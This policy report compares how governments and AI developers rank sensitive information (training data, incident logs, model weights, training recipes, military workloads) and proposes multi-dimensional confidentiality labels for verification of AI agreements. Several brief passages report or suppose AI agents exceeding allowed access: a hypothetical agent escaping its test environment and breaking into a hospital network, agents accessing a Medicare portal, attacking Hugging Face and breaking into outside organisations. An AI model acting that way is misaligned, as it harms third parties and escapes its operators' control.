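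A rival that reads such a summary learns which big websites a developer used, most of which it could have guessed, but not how the developer selected pages from those sites or how much weight it gave them in training. The owner of a big website, however, learns that the developer copied from it, while the owner of a small one may learn nothing. The template therefore protects the developer's methods for selecting and weighting data better than it protects the developer from lawsuits.

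### Training data as evidence

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the California law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's property as its own secret. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) points out that the data includes personal information and copyrighted works that xAI obtained from others. This argument is incomplete, because a company's choice and combination of public material can be a trade secret even if the material is not. But the objection identifies another reason to hide the list, which is that the material's owners might use the list to sue.

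A public summary of training data gives copyright holders only initial leads. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on one of her drawings. A summary might give her the name of a dataset and the period in which xAI collected it, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. If those leads are good enough to support a lawsuit, her lawyers can demand more detailed records. Courts often restrict who may see such records. xAI's lawyers cite an order in a case against OpenAI that protected OpenAI's training data from wider disclosure. A similar order could let the court and the illustrator's lawyers learn what is in xAI's data without revealing it to rivals.

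Anthropic's settlement with book authors shows how much money can depend on where data came from. Judge William Alsup had ruled earlier in the case that AI companies may train on legally bought books but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had downloaded pirated books and agreed to pay $1.5 billion. That is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). At $30 a copy, buying the same books would have cost less than $15 million.

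Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026). The case may not be over, since Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several objectors have appealed.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is an imperfect measure of what other developers risk. US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a company knowingly infringes. For 482,000 books, that is about $360 million to $72 billion, so Anthropic paid around four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. If publishing a list of sources would raise the chance of a similar settlement by 10 percentage points, the formula for disclosure risk gives an added risk of $150 million from that audience alone. A developer that bought or licensed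 all its data would face much less legal risk, but it might still want to hide the list from rivals.

This makes trade-secret claims hard to interpret. A developer that fears lawsuits from data owners has a reason to talk about competitors instead, because fear of being copied is easier to defend in court. One test would be to let developers disclose confidentially to a regulator, which Hattingh suggests might meet some of the public's need for information. A developer worried only about rivals should accept this if the regulator can keep a secret, while one worried about lawsuits would still fear a court order for the files. xAI's challenge to AB 2013 can't show which concern matters more, because the law requires public disclosure.

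### Incident logs and internal risk assessments

Internal records are a legal danger to a developer because they can show when it learned of a risk. Suppose that in March an employee warns in writing that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might break out of its test environment. The company releases the agent in May, and in June the agent breaks into a hospital's network. To win a negligence case, the hospital would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The March warning shows that the company knew of the danger two months before the release, and it might also persuade a court to award extra damages as punishment. Without the warning, the hospital would have to work out what the company knew from outside evidence.

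An incident in 2026 shows why the timing matters. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. The public dates don't show whether staff spent that time finding out what had happened or managers already understood the problem and waited, but OpenAI's internal records could.

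On 30 September an official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but the FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, including candid risk assessments, and use them as evidence in a case against the company.

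However, both companies have disclosed some embarrassing failures themselves. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests it had set up wrongly. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These reports are weaker evidence that developers would open their files. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret, and the added harm from publishing was smaller. A company also writes such a report after the event, when it can have lawyers check every sentence and can leave out who warned whom. An inspector who asked for the original log would see the warnings as people wrote them at the time.

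Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI seem more willing to let a chosen outside evaluator see a problem than to let the evaluator describe it in public. In September 2026 both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with access similar to an employee's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensions soon arose over publishing the evaluators' findings. It also cites reports of developers limiting evaluators' access to details of their models and giving them very little time.

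A treaty that required companies to hand over internal risk assessments could make those assessments less useful. If staff expect a court to read what they write, they may write less or raise their concerns by phone instead. Both the inspectorate and the company's own managers would then learn less from the assessments.

### Costs, customers and product plans

Disclosing commercial information can hurt a developer in its ordinary dealings with customers, rivals and investors. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that costs it $4 in computing. A large customer that learns the cost will ask for a discount. A rival that can do the same task for $3 learns that it could charge $3.50, a price the developer could match only at a loss. If the task instead costs the developer $12, investors who find out may decide that the company is worth less than they thought. Disclosing a product plan can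 also cause losses before the product exists, since a rival can hurry its own launch and customers can put off buying.

In their index, Wan and colleagues ask for much of this information, including what a model cost to build, the company's five largest business customers and five largest government contracts, and its plans for future models. Companies' weak scores on usage and impact fit the idea that they consider such facts sensitive. But commercial secrets usually expire sooner than technical ones. A launch date is worthless to rivals after the launch, and prices and costs change with each generation of chips. A good training method may stay useful for several generations of models.

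Companies also give up commercial secrets when disclosure helps them sell. In the same filing that defended its data secrets, xAI boasted that its models had "consistently topped performance benchmarks". Public rankings make such claims valuable because the winner can repeat them to customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely used index. Rivals can't learn from test scores how to achieve them, so a developer can advertise its results and still guard its methods.

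Some AI developers publicise how many chips they have, but training compute is one of the categories that companies disclose least. xAI has promoted Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, as a machine with 200,000 AI chips, a number big enough to impress investors and recruits. Disclosing the compute used for a particular model is more sensitive because it reveals what the model cost and part of how it was trained, whereas the size of a cluster shows what a company could do.

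Even an advertised number can become sensitive when an inspector checks it. A company that has told investors it runs 200,000 chips, when 50,000 of them are still in boxes, would not want an official count. Negotiators therefore cannot infer from a company's publicity about its cluster that it would accept a verified figure.

### Different kinds of company

Closed developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their leading models, so they keep both the weights and the recipe secret. Open-weight developers let anyone download the weights but still hide their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

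Open-weight developers may withhold their training data because they often have no right to redistribute other people's books and articles. That doesn't explain why they also withhold a full description of the data. They plausibly fear lawsuits and rivals, which would mean they consider details of the data more sensitive than the finished model. Public bodies with no products to sell can be more open. Mozilla credits a Swiss public consortium with releasing a model's weights, data and training code.

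Companies that release their models' weights can still be secretive in other ways. In Wan and colleagues' index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Openness about data can be a selling point with these customers, who may demand to know where a model's data came from because they could face legal trouble for using it.

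Cloud providers and chip makers train few or none of the leading models, and the index doesn't measure their hardware businesses, so their rankings have to be inferred mostly from what they sell. A cloud provider holds its customers' secrets as well as its own. If it rents chips to two competing developers and its logs leak, each could learn what the other is doing, and either could sue the provider for breach of contract. It probably ranks customer identities, workloads and the security of its buildings highest. Amazon and Google both rent out chips and build their own models, so they also have a developer's concerns.

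For chip makers such as Nvidia, the most damaging disclosures would be of their designs and their customers' orders. Nvidia reports its total sales every quarter. Its filings also give the share of revenue from its largest customers, but identify those customers only by letter.

Verification could also expose chip designs. Baker and colleagues discuss using security features built into chips to record what the chips do. States would need to check the chips for hidden weaknesses, and one way is to scan a finished chip and compare it with its design files, the chip maker's equivalent of a training recipe. Baker and colleagues also propose open-source designs for the security features, which could leave less of the chip maker's own design for inspectors to examine.

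| Kind of company | Probably guards most closely | Often discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | Weights, training recipe, details of data | Test scores, total number of chips |
| Open-weight developer | Sources and mix of data | Weights, test scores |
| Cloud provider | Customers, workloads, site security | Regions served, planned investment |
| Chip maker | Chip designs, customers' orders | Chip performance, total sales |

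The differences matter when one company holds information about another. An inspector who wants to know how long a model took to train could ask the developer, which knows what the answer would reveal. A cloud provider asked the same question may treat the answer as ordinary billing data and disclose part of its customer's training method without realizing it.

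## Why do the two rankings differ, and where do they agree?

Governments and companies rank AI information differently mainly because they fear different audiences. They also stand to lose different things, have different remedies after a leak, and need to keep secrets for different lengths of time. The table compares their concerns about the ten kinds of information an AI agreement might expose. Its placements are judgements based on what governments have exempted or hidden and what companies have published, withheld or fought over in court. "Company" means a closed developer unless otherwise noted.

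| | Kind of information | State's concern | Company's concern | Audience the state fears | Audience the company fears | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre location and layout | High | Low for location, medium for layout | Enemy armed forces | Saboteurs, thieves | No |
| 2 | Chip counts | Medium to high, depending on the state's position | Low for totals, medium for a single model | Rival states | Rival firms, investors | Partly |
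| 3 | Military and intelligence workloads | High | Low, but high for a cloud provider that runs them | Rival states, the public | The military customer, its enemies | Depends on the company |
| 4 | Measured capabilities of unreleased models | High for a leading state | Medium | Rival states | Rival firms, regulators | Partly |
| 5 | Model weights | High | High, except for open-weight developers | Rival states, criminals | Rival firms, thieves | Yes, mostly |
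| 6 | Training recipe | Medium and rising | High | Rival states | Rival firms | Increasingly |
| 7 | Training-data sources | Low to medium | High | Rival states | Copyright owners, courts, rival firms | No |
| 8 | Safety incidents and internal risk assessments | Low, unless military systems are involved | High | Rival states | Plaintiffs, regulators, the public | No |
| 9 | Customers, costs and product plans | Low, except for government contracts | Medium | Rival states | Rival firms, customers, investors | No |
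| 10 | Security measures and weaknesses | High | High | Rival states, saboteurs | Thieves, saboteurs, customers | Yes |

Some of the widest gaps between the two rankings are over data-centre locations, training-data sources and incident records. A data centre's coordinates are useful to an enemy air force but not to a copyright lawyer, while a list of pirated books in the training data is mostly useful to the lawyer.

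### Four reasons for the difference

A government mainly fears a rival state, whereas a company must also consider competitors, plaintiffs and its own regulators, so an arrangement that reassures one can alarm the other. Suppose an agreement requires a developer to disclose its incident records. The defence ministry would want the records to go to a domestic regulator, not foreign inspectors. The developer might prefer foreign inspectors who read the records on its premises and take no copies, because a domestic court could demand the regulator's files.

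Governments and developers may disagree about who is a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, observe that companies often cooperate with firms in rival countries for reasons unrelated to geopolitics, such as depending on each other in a supply chain or wanting access to each other's markets. A chip maker can therefore see a foreign cloud provider as a customer while the chip maker's government sees it as a supplier to a rival's military.

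Governments and companies also face different harms from a leak. For a state, a leak can lead to deaths or weaken its strategic position, and the strategic loss depends on what its rival gains. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, a leading state may refuse to cooperate on AI safety if the work would help its rival catch up, even if both would benefit. A company mostly loses money, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If thieves steal a model from a company worth $50 billion and use it to cause $200 billion of damage, the owners can lose at most $50 billion, so they have too little reason to guard against the other $150 billion. The government has to care about all of the damage and any deaths. So a company and its government may disagree about how much to spend on protecting an item even when both put it at the top of their rankings.

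Companies also have remedies that states lack. In 2018 Uber settled a lawsuit over self-driving car secrets by giving Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, shares worth about $245 million. Courts can also order a competitor to stop using a stolen secret, or restrict who sees it during a trial. A state can leave the agreement or retaliate if a rival learns where its missiles or data centres are, but no court can undo the disclosure, and money would not make up for deaths in an attack.

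A company's remedies are much weaker against foreign thieves. Foreign governments are largely immune from lawsuits in American courts, and a judgment against a foreign firm may be impossible to enforce. A company has almost as little recourse against either as a state does, which helps explain why American developers have asked their government for protection.

Some secrets also matter for longer than others. A data centre's location stays useful to an enemy as long as the building stands, but a training method's advantage may disappear within months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a secret method halves the compute a developer needs, the rest of the field would match it by other means in about eight months at the slow rate and two months at the fast one. The inventor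 may keep using the method for years after that, but it no longer provides a lead. A list of data sources can expose a developer to lawsuits for longer, since American copyright owners have three years to sue and many courts start counting only when the owner discovers the copying.

### Shared fears about weights and security

Governments and closed developers both have strong reasons to protect model weights. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a few are enough to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Barnett also says that a state could probably never prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. If weights were stolen, the developer would therefore lose its product, and a rival state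 or criminal group could gain a capability that nobody could take back.

Open-weight developers are the exception, but their governments may still want the weights kept in the country, so the government can be more secretive than the company.

Governments and developers both rank security weaknesses high because these can expose other secrets. An intruder might use a gap in a data centre's network to steal a company's recipe or an army's workload log. Both sides would therefore want inspectors to confirm that a site is secure without learning how to break in. They agree less about domestic disclosure. A government wants to know where its leading developers are vulnerable, while a developer may worry that customers or regulators will find out too.

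### American controls on chips and models

The two rankings have become more similar as governments have begun to treat commercial AI as a national asset. The United States started with chips, and has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. Bucknall and colleagues describe these controls as explicitly designed to preserve an American lead.

Controls on weights have been less stable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A year later the US Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, according to headlines in a Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 22 June 2026. The department had withdrawn an export-control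 order on Anthropic's core models by 6 July, according to a later issue of the bulletin. The two items probably concern the same order. The 2025 rule and the Anthropic order suggest that the US government is willing to treat models as controlled technology but has not settled on a lasting way to do it.

The American government has offered to help companies guard their secrets. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, staff vetting, joint security exercises and better physical and cyber protection for data centres. Companies may also get the kind of technical support the government gives defence contractors.

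Under the same memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The definition of these technologies is broad enough to include chips, data pipelines, models and security measures. A foreign developer's training recipe is therefore a likely target for American spies, which gives the developer's government a reason to protect it that is unrelated to the developer's profits.

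### Copying models through their outputs

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights by asking the model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Engineers call this distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over firms that distill a competitor's model without permission.

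OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in February 2026. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. That averages about 670 messages per account, few enough that many of the accounts might have looked like ordinary customers.

This commercial complaint became government policy on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum (NSTM-4) accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls it the first major US response to the companies' complaints. The administration promised to share intelligence with developers, help them coordinate their defences,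 develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

Congress considered going further. The day before, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which describes such copying as a threat to national security. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the firms responsible, create a public list of them, and authorise sanctions. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about three Chinese developers, and sent a message to Beijing.

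The evidence for the threat is one-sided. Just Security acknowledges that nothing public shows how much any particular Chinese developer depends on distillation, and that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the companies that say they were copied. Those companies gain if Washington punishes their competitors. Even NSTM-4 says the copies don't match the original's full performance, although they can come close on selected tests at a lower cost. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai see the memorandum as a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about Chinese AI.

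An inspection could also expose a model's answers to rivals, who could use them for distillation. The added risk is small if the model is already on sale, because anyone can buy its answers. An unreleased model's answers are more sensitive because rivals have no other way to get them. But a safety test of a few thousand questions would provide far less material than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic described. An agreement could reduce the risk further by limiting the number of questions and keeping the answers on the developer's site.

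### China's limits on sharing abroad

China has gone further than the United States in restricting what its companies and their staff may share. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk, developers would need a licence to export a frontier model's weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture or methods for training it efficiently. These items cover most of what companies themselves keep secret about how they train models.

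The draft would cover a model if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or if it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had passed the first threshold by 20 October, but four released since mid-2024 had passed the second.

Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry justified the proposal by citing the risk that hostile groups might use AI to attack infrastructure, defence industries or government systems. ChinaTalk sees a commercial purpose too, and notes that Xi Jinping told a study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property affects national security. If Chinese officials see the two purposes as one, a negotiator who asks whether China is hiding a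 recipe for commercial or military reasons may not get a useful answer.

Governments and developers can both guard training data, but for different reasons. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the proposed curbs refer to models trained on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. The state fears what the data might reveal about the country, while the developer fears competitors and the data's owners. Anonymising the data might satisfy the state but still leave the developer open to a copyright claim.

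The proposal also shows that the interests of the Chinese state and its companies can diverge. Many Chinese developers publish their weights because it wins them users and trust abroad. The ministry would exempt technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to release new models before the rule takes effect. It also promises automatic licences for some open-source work, so the rule's effect on future releases will depend on how officials apply it.

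In the meantime, companies must register exports of all 40 technologies. They must register if they sell the technology, license it abroad or give a foreign owner control of it, and the ministry can add other cases later. A treaty inspection doesn't fit any of these three cases. But if the ministry decided that showing source code to a foreign inspector was an export, a Chinese developer might need its permission first.

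China also restricts foreign travel by people who know the secrets. In May, Bloomberg reported that some AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By September, the authorities had extended the requirement to some of their spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but a published regulation also restricts travel. Since 15 September, officials have been able to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person broke export-control rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (CMS, *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, 2026).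 If an agreement relied on interviews with engineers, the interviews would probably have to take place in China, and the agreement might need to protect the engineers from punishment for what they said.

### Companies that hold their government's secrets

Some companies keep secrets that belong to their governments. In May 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Such a company can't decide alone what to show an inspector. It could disclose a bank's workloads with the bank's permission, but if it disclosed classified ones without government approval, its staff could go to prison. So it ranks disclosing military workloads as the greatest risk, even if they have no commercial value to it.

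The company may not know exactly what it is hiding. Microsoft acted against Israel's Unit 8200 only after journalists reported what the unit was doing on its cloud. Such a provider could easily disclose a military secret by accident, for instance by giving inspectors billing records that show a sudden rise in one customer's use.

Government contracts can also restrict the checks a company may accept. The White House memorandum requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval. Some verification proposals would let an outside body switch off chips used to break the rules. An American cloud provider could hardly allow that on machines the armed forces use, even if it found the commercial risk acceptable.

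At the other extreme, a state-owned or closely directed developer may have no ranking of its own. The UAE's national security adviser has chaired G42, which leads the country's huge data-centre project. Such a company is unlikely to resist its government in public over what to tell inspectors. It might still hide problems from its own government. Soviet factory managers, who worked for the state, routinely understated what their plants could produce so that planners would set easier targets. A state-owned AI developer could have similar reasons to conceal a failed training run or a security breach.

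Governments also disagree about which companies are separate from their states. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Alibaba sued the department later that month (Shenzhen bulletin, 29 June). The travel restrictions suggest that Beijing does not trust private developers to keep its secrets unaided. Beijing also made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, which suggests the same distrust. Manus's owners had agreed to the sale, and Beijing would not have needed to intervene if they had shared its ranking of the risks.

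### Will states take over AI development?

One could argue that the difference between the two rankings is temporary. As models become more useful for hacking and war, governments may take over their development, and a single public body would then own the secrets. Chinese travel permits and American help with vetting would be early steps in that direction. Nuclear energy offers a precedent. In 1946 Congress gave the US government a near-monopoly on nuclear materials and reactors and made most of the related knowledge secret.

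But Congress opened reactor ownership to private companies in 1954, and current American policy depends on having several competing AI suppliers. In its memorandum, the White House complains of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to buy advanced models from more than one company. Competing suppliers will still hide their methods from each other, and sometimes from the government. The Pentagon has struggled for years to get technical data about its F-35 fighter jets from Lockheed Martin, which considers much of it proprietary.

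Even a full government takeover would leave some commercial concerns. When a contractor infringes a copyright while working for the US government with its consent, the copyright owner can sue only the government, and only for money. A takeover could move future claims over training data from the developer to the state, giving the state its own reason to keep the data's sources secret. Claims over models the company had already trained for its own business would remain.

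The trend is most convincing for weights and training recipes, where the company and its government increasingly fear the same foreign rivals. It is much weaker for data sources, incident records and customer lists, because the most threatening audiences for that information are domestic. A government that helps a developer keep Chinese competitors out of its systems may also be investigating that developer, as the FTC is doing with OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless governments take over the leading developers before negotiations begin, an agreement will have to deal with both rankings.

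## Why is it hard to fit both rankings into one set of tiers?

A regime with one set of tiers needs one ranking of what is sensitive, so if a state and a company rank things differently, negotiators have to merge their rankings. The simple ways to do this either put almost everything in the top tier or leave out something that one party considers vital.

Suppose a state and a developer each score six kinds of information from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented but roughly follow the concerns of governments and closed developers. Anything that scores 8 or more goes in the top tier, where inspectors might have to read documents on site and leave without copies.

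| Information | State | Firm | Higher score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military workloads | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Model weights | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Location and layout | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Training recipe | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Training-data sources | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Six items form 15 pairs. The state and the firm both put weights above location, so they agree on that pair. The state puts military workloads above the training recipe and the firm does the opposite, so they disagree on that one. Altogether they agree on 6 pairs and disagree on 9. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are, subtracts the disagreements from the agreements and divides by the number of pairs:

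$$\tau=\frac{6-9}{15}=-0.2$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and near 0 for rankings with little relation to each other. The tau of −0.2 here indicates mild disagreement overall, but the state and the firm disagree more strongly once model weights, which both want to protect, are excluded. Four of the six pairs they rank in the same order include weights. Without weights, they agree on only 2 of the remaining 10 pairs, and tau falls to −0.6.

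### Rules for merging the scores

If each set the tiers alone, the government would put military workloads, model weights and location in the top tier, while the developer would put model weights, the training recipe and data sources there.

The most cautious way to merge the rankings is to use the higher of the two scores for each item. Neither party's secrets are downgraded, but five of the six items end up in the top tier, so the tiers barely separate the items. Strict handling also adds inspection time. If each top-tier item needs five inspector-days at a site and every other item needs one, a site takes 26 inspector-days, compared with 18 under either party's own ranking. The rule also rewards exaggeration, since either party can move an item to the top tier by scoring it 8.

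Averaging has the opposite problem, because only weights stay in the top tier. Military workloads drop to 6.5, below the training recipe at 7, and no state would accept rules that protected a company's training method more strictly than its own army's operations. The state can't fix this by inflating its score for military workloads, which is already the maximum, so their average reaches 8 only if the firm gives them at least 6.

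Negotiators could give the state's scores more weight. This has some precedent, since Baker and colleagues observe that past verification had to avoid leaks that threatened security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. If the state's score counts three times as much as the firm's, military workloads rise to 8.25 and return to the top tier. But the recipe falls to 6 and data sources to 3.5, which puts the firm's second and third most sensitive items at the bottom of the list. Location, at 6.5, still misses the top tier.

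Moving the threshold doesn't help much either. With the higher-score rule and a threshold of 9, the top tier shrinks to military workloads, weights and the recipe, and each party loses one item it wanted there. Using averages and a threshold of 6.5 returns military workloads to the top tier, but it also adds the capabilities of unreleased models, which neither party would have put there, and still leaves out location and data sources.

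Averaging also assumes that a score of 8 from a state and an 8 from a firm represent the same amount of harm. This is hard to check when the state is thinking of deaths in an air strike and the firm is thinking of lost revenue. The higher-score rule avoids this comparison by putting everything from either party's top tier into the combined top tier, which is also why that tier is so crowded.

### Labels with more than one dimension

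The alternative is to keep the scores separate. Military classification systems often combine levels, such as secret and top secret, with compartments for different subjects. Someone with top-secret clearance can't open a secret file on submarines unless they are also cleared for the submarine compartment. By contrast, the inspectorate for the chemical weapons treaty grades its confidential information on a single scale.

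The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave such systems a general mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In a system with levels and compartments, each label has a level $L$ and a set of compartments $K$. Information may flow from one label to another only if

$$L_1\le L_2 \quad\text{and}\quad K_1\subseteq K_2$$

Information can move only to a destination that has at least as high a level as the source and includes all of its compartments. A document that combines two sources takes the higher level and all the compartments of both. Many pairs of labels can't be ranked. For example, a secret file on submarines is neither above nor below a secret file on satellites, and nobody has to decide which is more sensitive.

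An AI agreement could similarly give each item one level for the state and another for the firm. With the same threshold of 8, the six items divide as follows.

| | High for the firm | Lower for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| **High for the state** | Model weights | Military workloads; location and layout |
| **Lower for the state** | Training recipe; training-data sources | Capabilities of unreleased models |

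Each level can have its own handling rule. The rule for items rated high for the state might exclude inspectors from rival countries. The rule for items rated high for the firm might exclude anyone who also works for a competitor and forbid copies in files that a court could demand. Military workloads then get the protection the state wants without subjecting inspectors to the firm's rules. Nobody has to compare deaths with lost revenue. Labels that use the full scores rank the six pairs on which the parties agree and leave the other nine unranked.

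Denning's rule for combined documents applies to the workload log of a data centre that an army shares with a developer. The state ranks the army's entries high, and the developer ranks its own training runs high, so the complete log needs both kinds of protection, as model weights do. If the operator splits the log into an army file and a developer file before the inspection, each file needs only one kind.

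Some AI proposals sort information by audience. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that when an independent evaluator examines an AI system, the company and the body that supervises evaluators should receive the full report. A business that uses another company's model would learn how the model performs in its own setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous findings from many evaluations, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites as a precedent the "third party rule" from intelligence sharing, under which an agency can't pass on an ally's secret without the ally's consent.

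### What the extra dimensions cost

A tier system needs more rules when it ranks items on more than one scale. One scale with three levels needs only three labels, but a three-level scale for the state combined with another for the firm needs nine. If each label instead lists which of five audiences may see an item (a rival state, a rival firm, a regulator, a court or the public), there are 32 possible combinations. Officials don't have to write a separate rule for each combination, but they do have to check that the rules work together.

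Sometimes the two rankings won't fit into one set of tiers. Suppose the state bars foreign inspectors from reading a log, and the firm bars any domestic authority whose files a court could demand. If the only possible readers are foreign inspectors and such an authority, nobody may read the log, and the check can't go ahead until the state or the firm makes an exception.

There are also more labels to dispute. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to request further access in writing and give reasons. A company that objected would propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding documents. This might work for commercial secrets, but it is harder to imagine a government letting an outside arbitrator decide whether its military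 secrets are labeled correctly.

Finally, two-dimensional labels record where the state and the firm disagree, but they don't establish which check is least intrusive overall. Counting chips on site exposes location and layout, which the state scores at 8 and the firm at 2. Reviewing training code exposes the recipe, which the state scores at 5 and the firm at 9. The state would prefer the code review and the firm would prefer the chip count, so negotiators would still have to choose between them.

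Ranking checks by how much permission they need doesn't solve the problem, because a check that needs none can still reveal a lot. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ten methods into five that states can use unilaterally, three that need access to the inspected state's facilities, and two that need rules about chip hardware. Whistleblowers are in the first group because they need no permission from the state they report on, but an engineer could reveal the training recipe, the incident log and the army's workloads in one conversation.

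### Existing laws that protect both interests

Legislators have already tried to protect commercial and national-security secrets with the same rules. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws.

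The redaction rule resembles the higher-score rule because any one of these grounds is enough. This works for published documents because their only audience is the public, so the developer only has to decide whether to print a passage. The law also requires a simple kind of label, a description and justification of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and the developer must keep the full text for five years. But the developer makes the first judgement about national security as well as its own trade secrets, and it may know little about what would help an enemy.

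SB 53 protects some kinds of documents more strongly than others, even though the interests at stake are much the same. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The office may show these summaries only to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from public-records requests. State officials may pass incident reports to legislators or federal agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. In its annual summary of incidents, the office must leave out anything that would compromise those interests.

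Article 78 of the EU's AI Act imposes confidentiality duties on the authorities that apply the Act. Recital 167 lists the interests they should protect, including trade secrets, national security, classified information and the integrity of criminal proceedings, but doesn't rank them. This is fine when secrecy serves all of them, but sometimes they conflict. For example, a security agency may want a model's source code to look for hidden weaknesses, while the developer wants to keep that code secret.

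Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 favours companies. He writes that regulators may demand only what is strictly necessary, while a company can often delay them merely by asserting that something is secret. He also complains that the Act doesn't distinguish between publishing information and showing it to a regulator in confidence. He would give companies 30 days to justify a secrecy claim, after which the regulator could see the material in a secure setting. Gauci is a practising lawyer making a case for reform, and he doesn't give an example of Article 78 actually blocking an investigation. But a single scale of secrecy does obscure his distinction between disclosure to the public and disclosure to a regulator.

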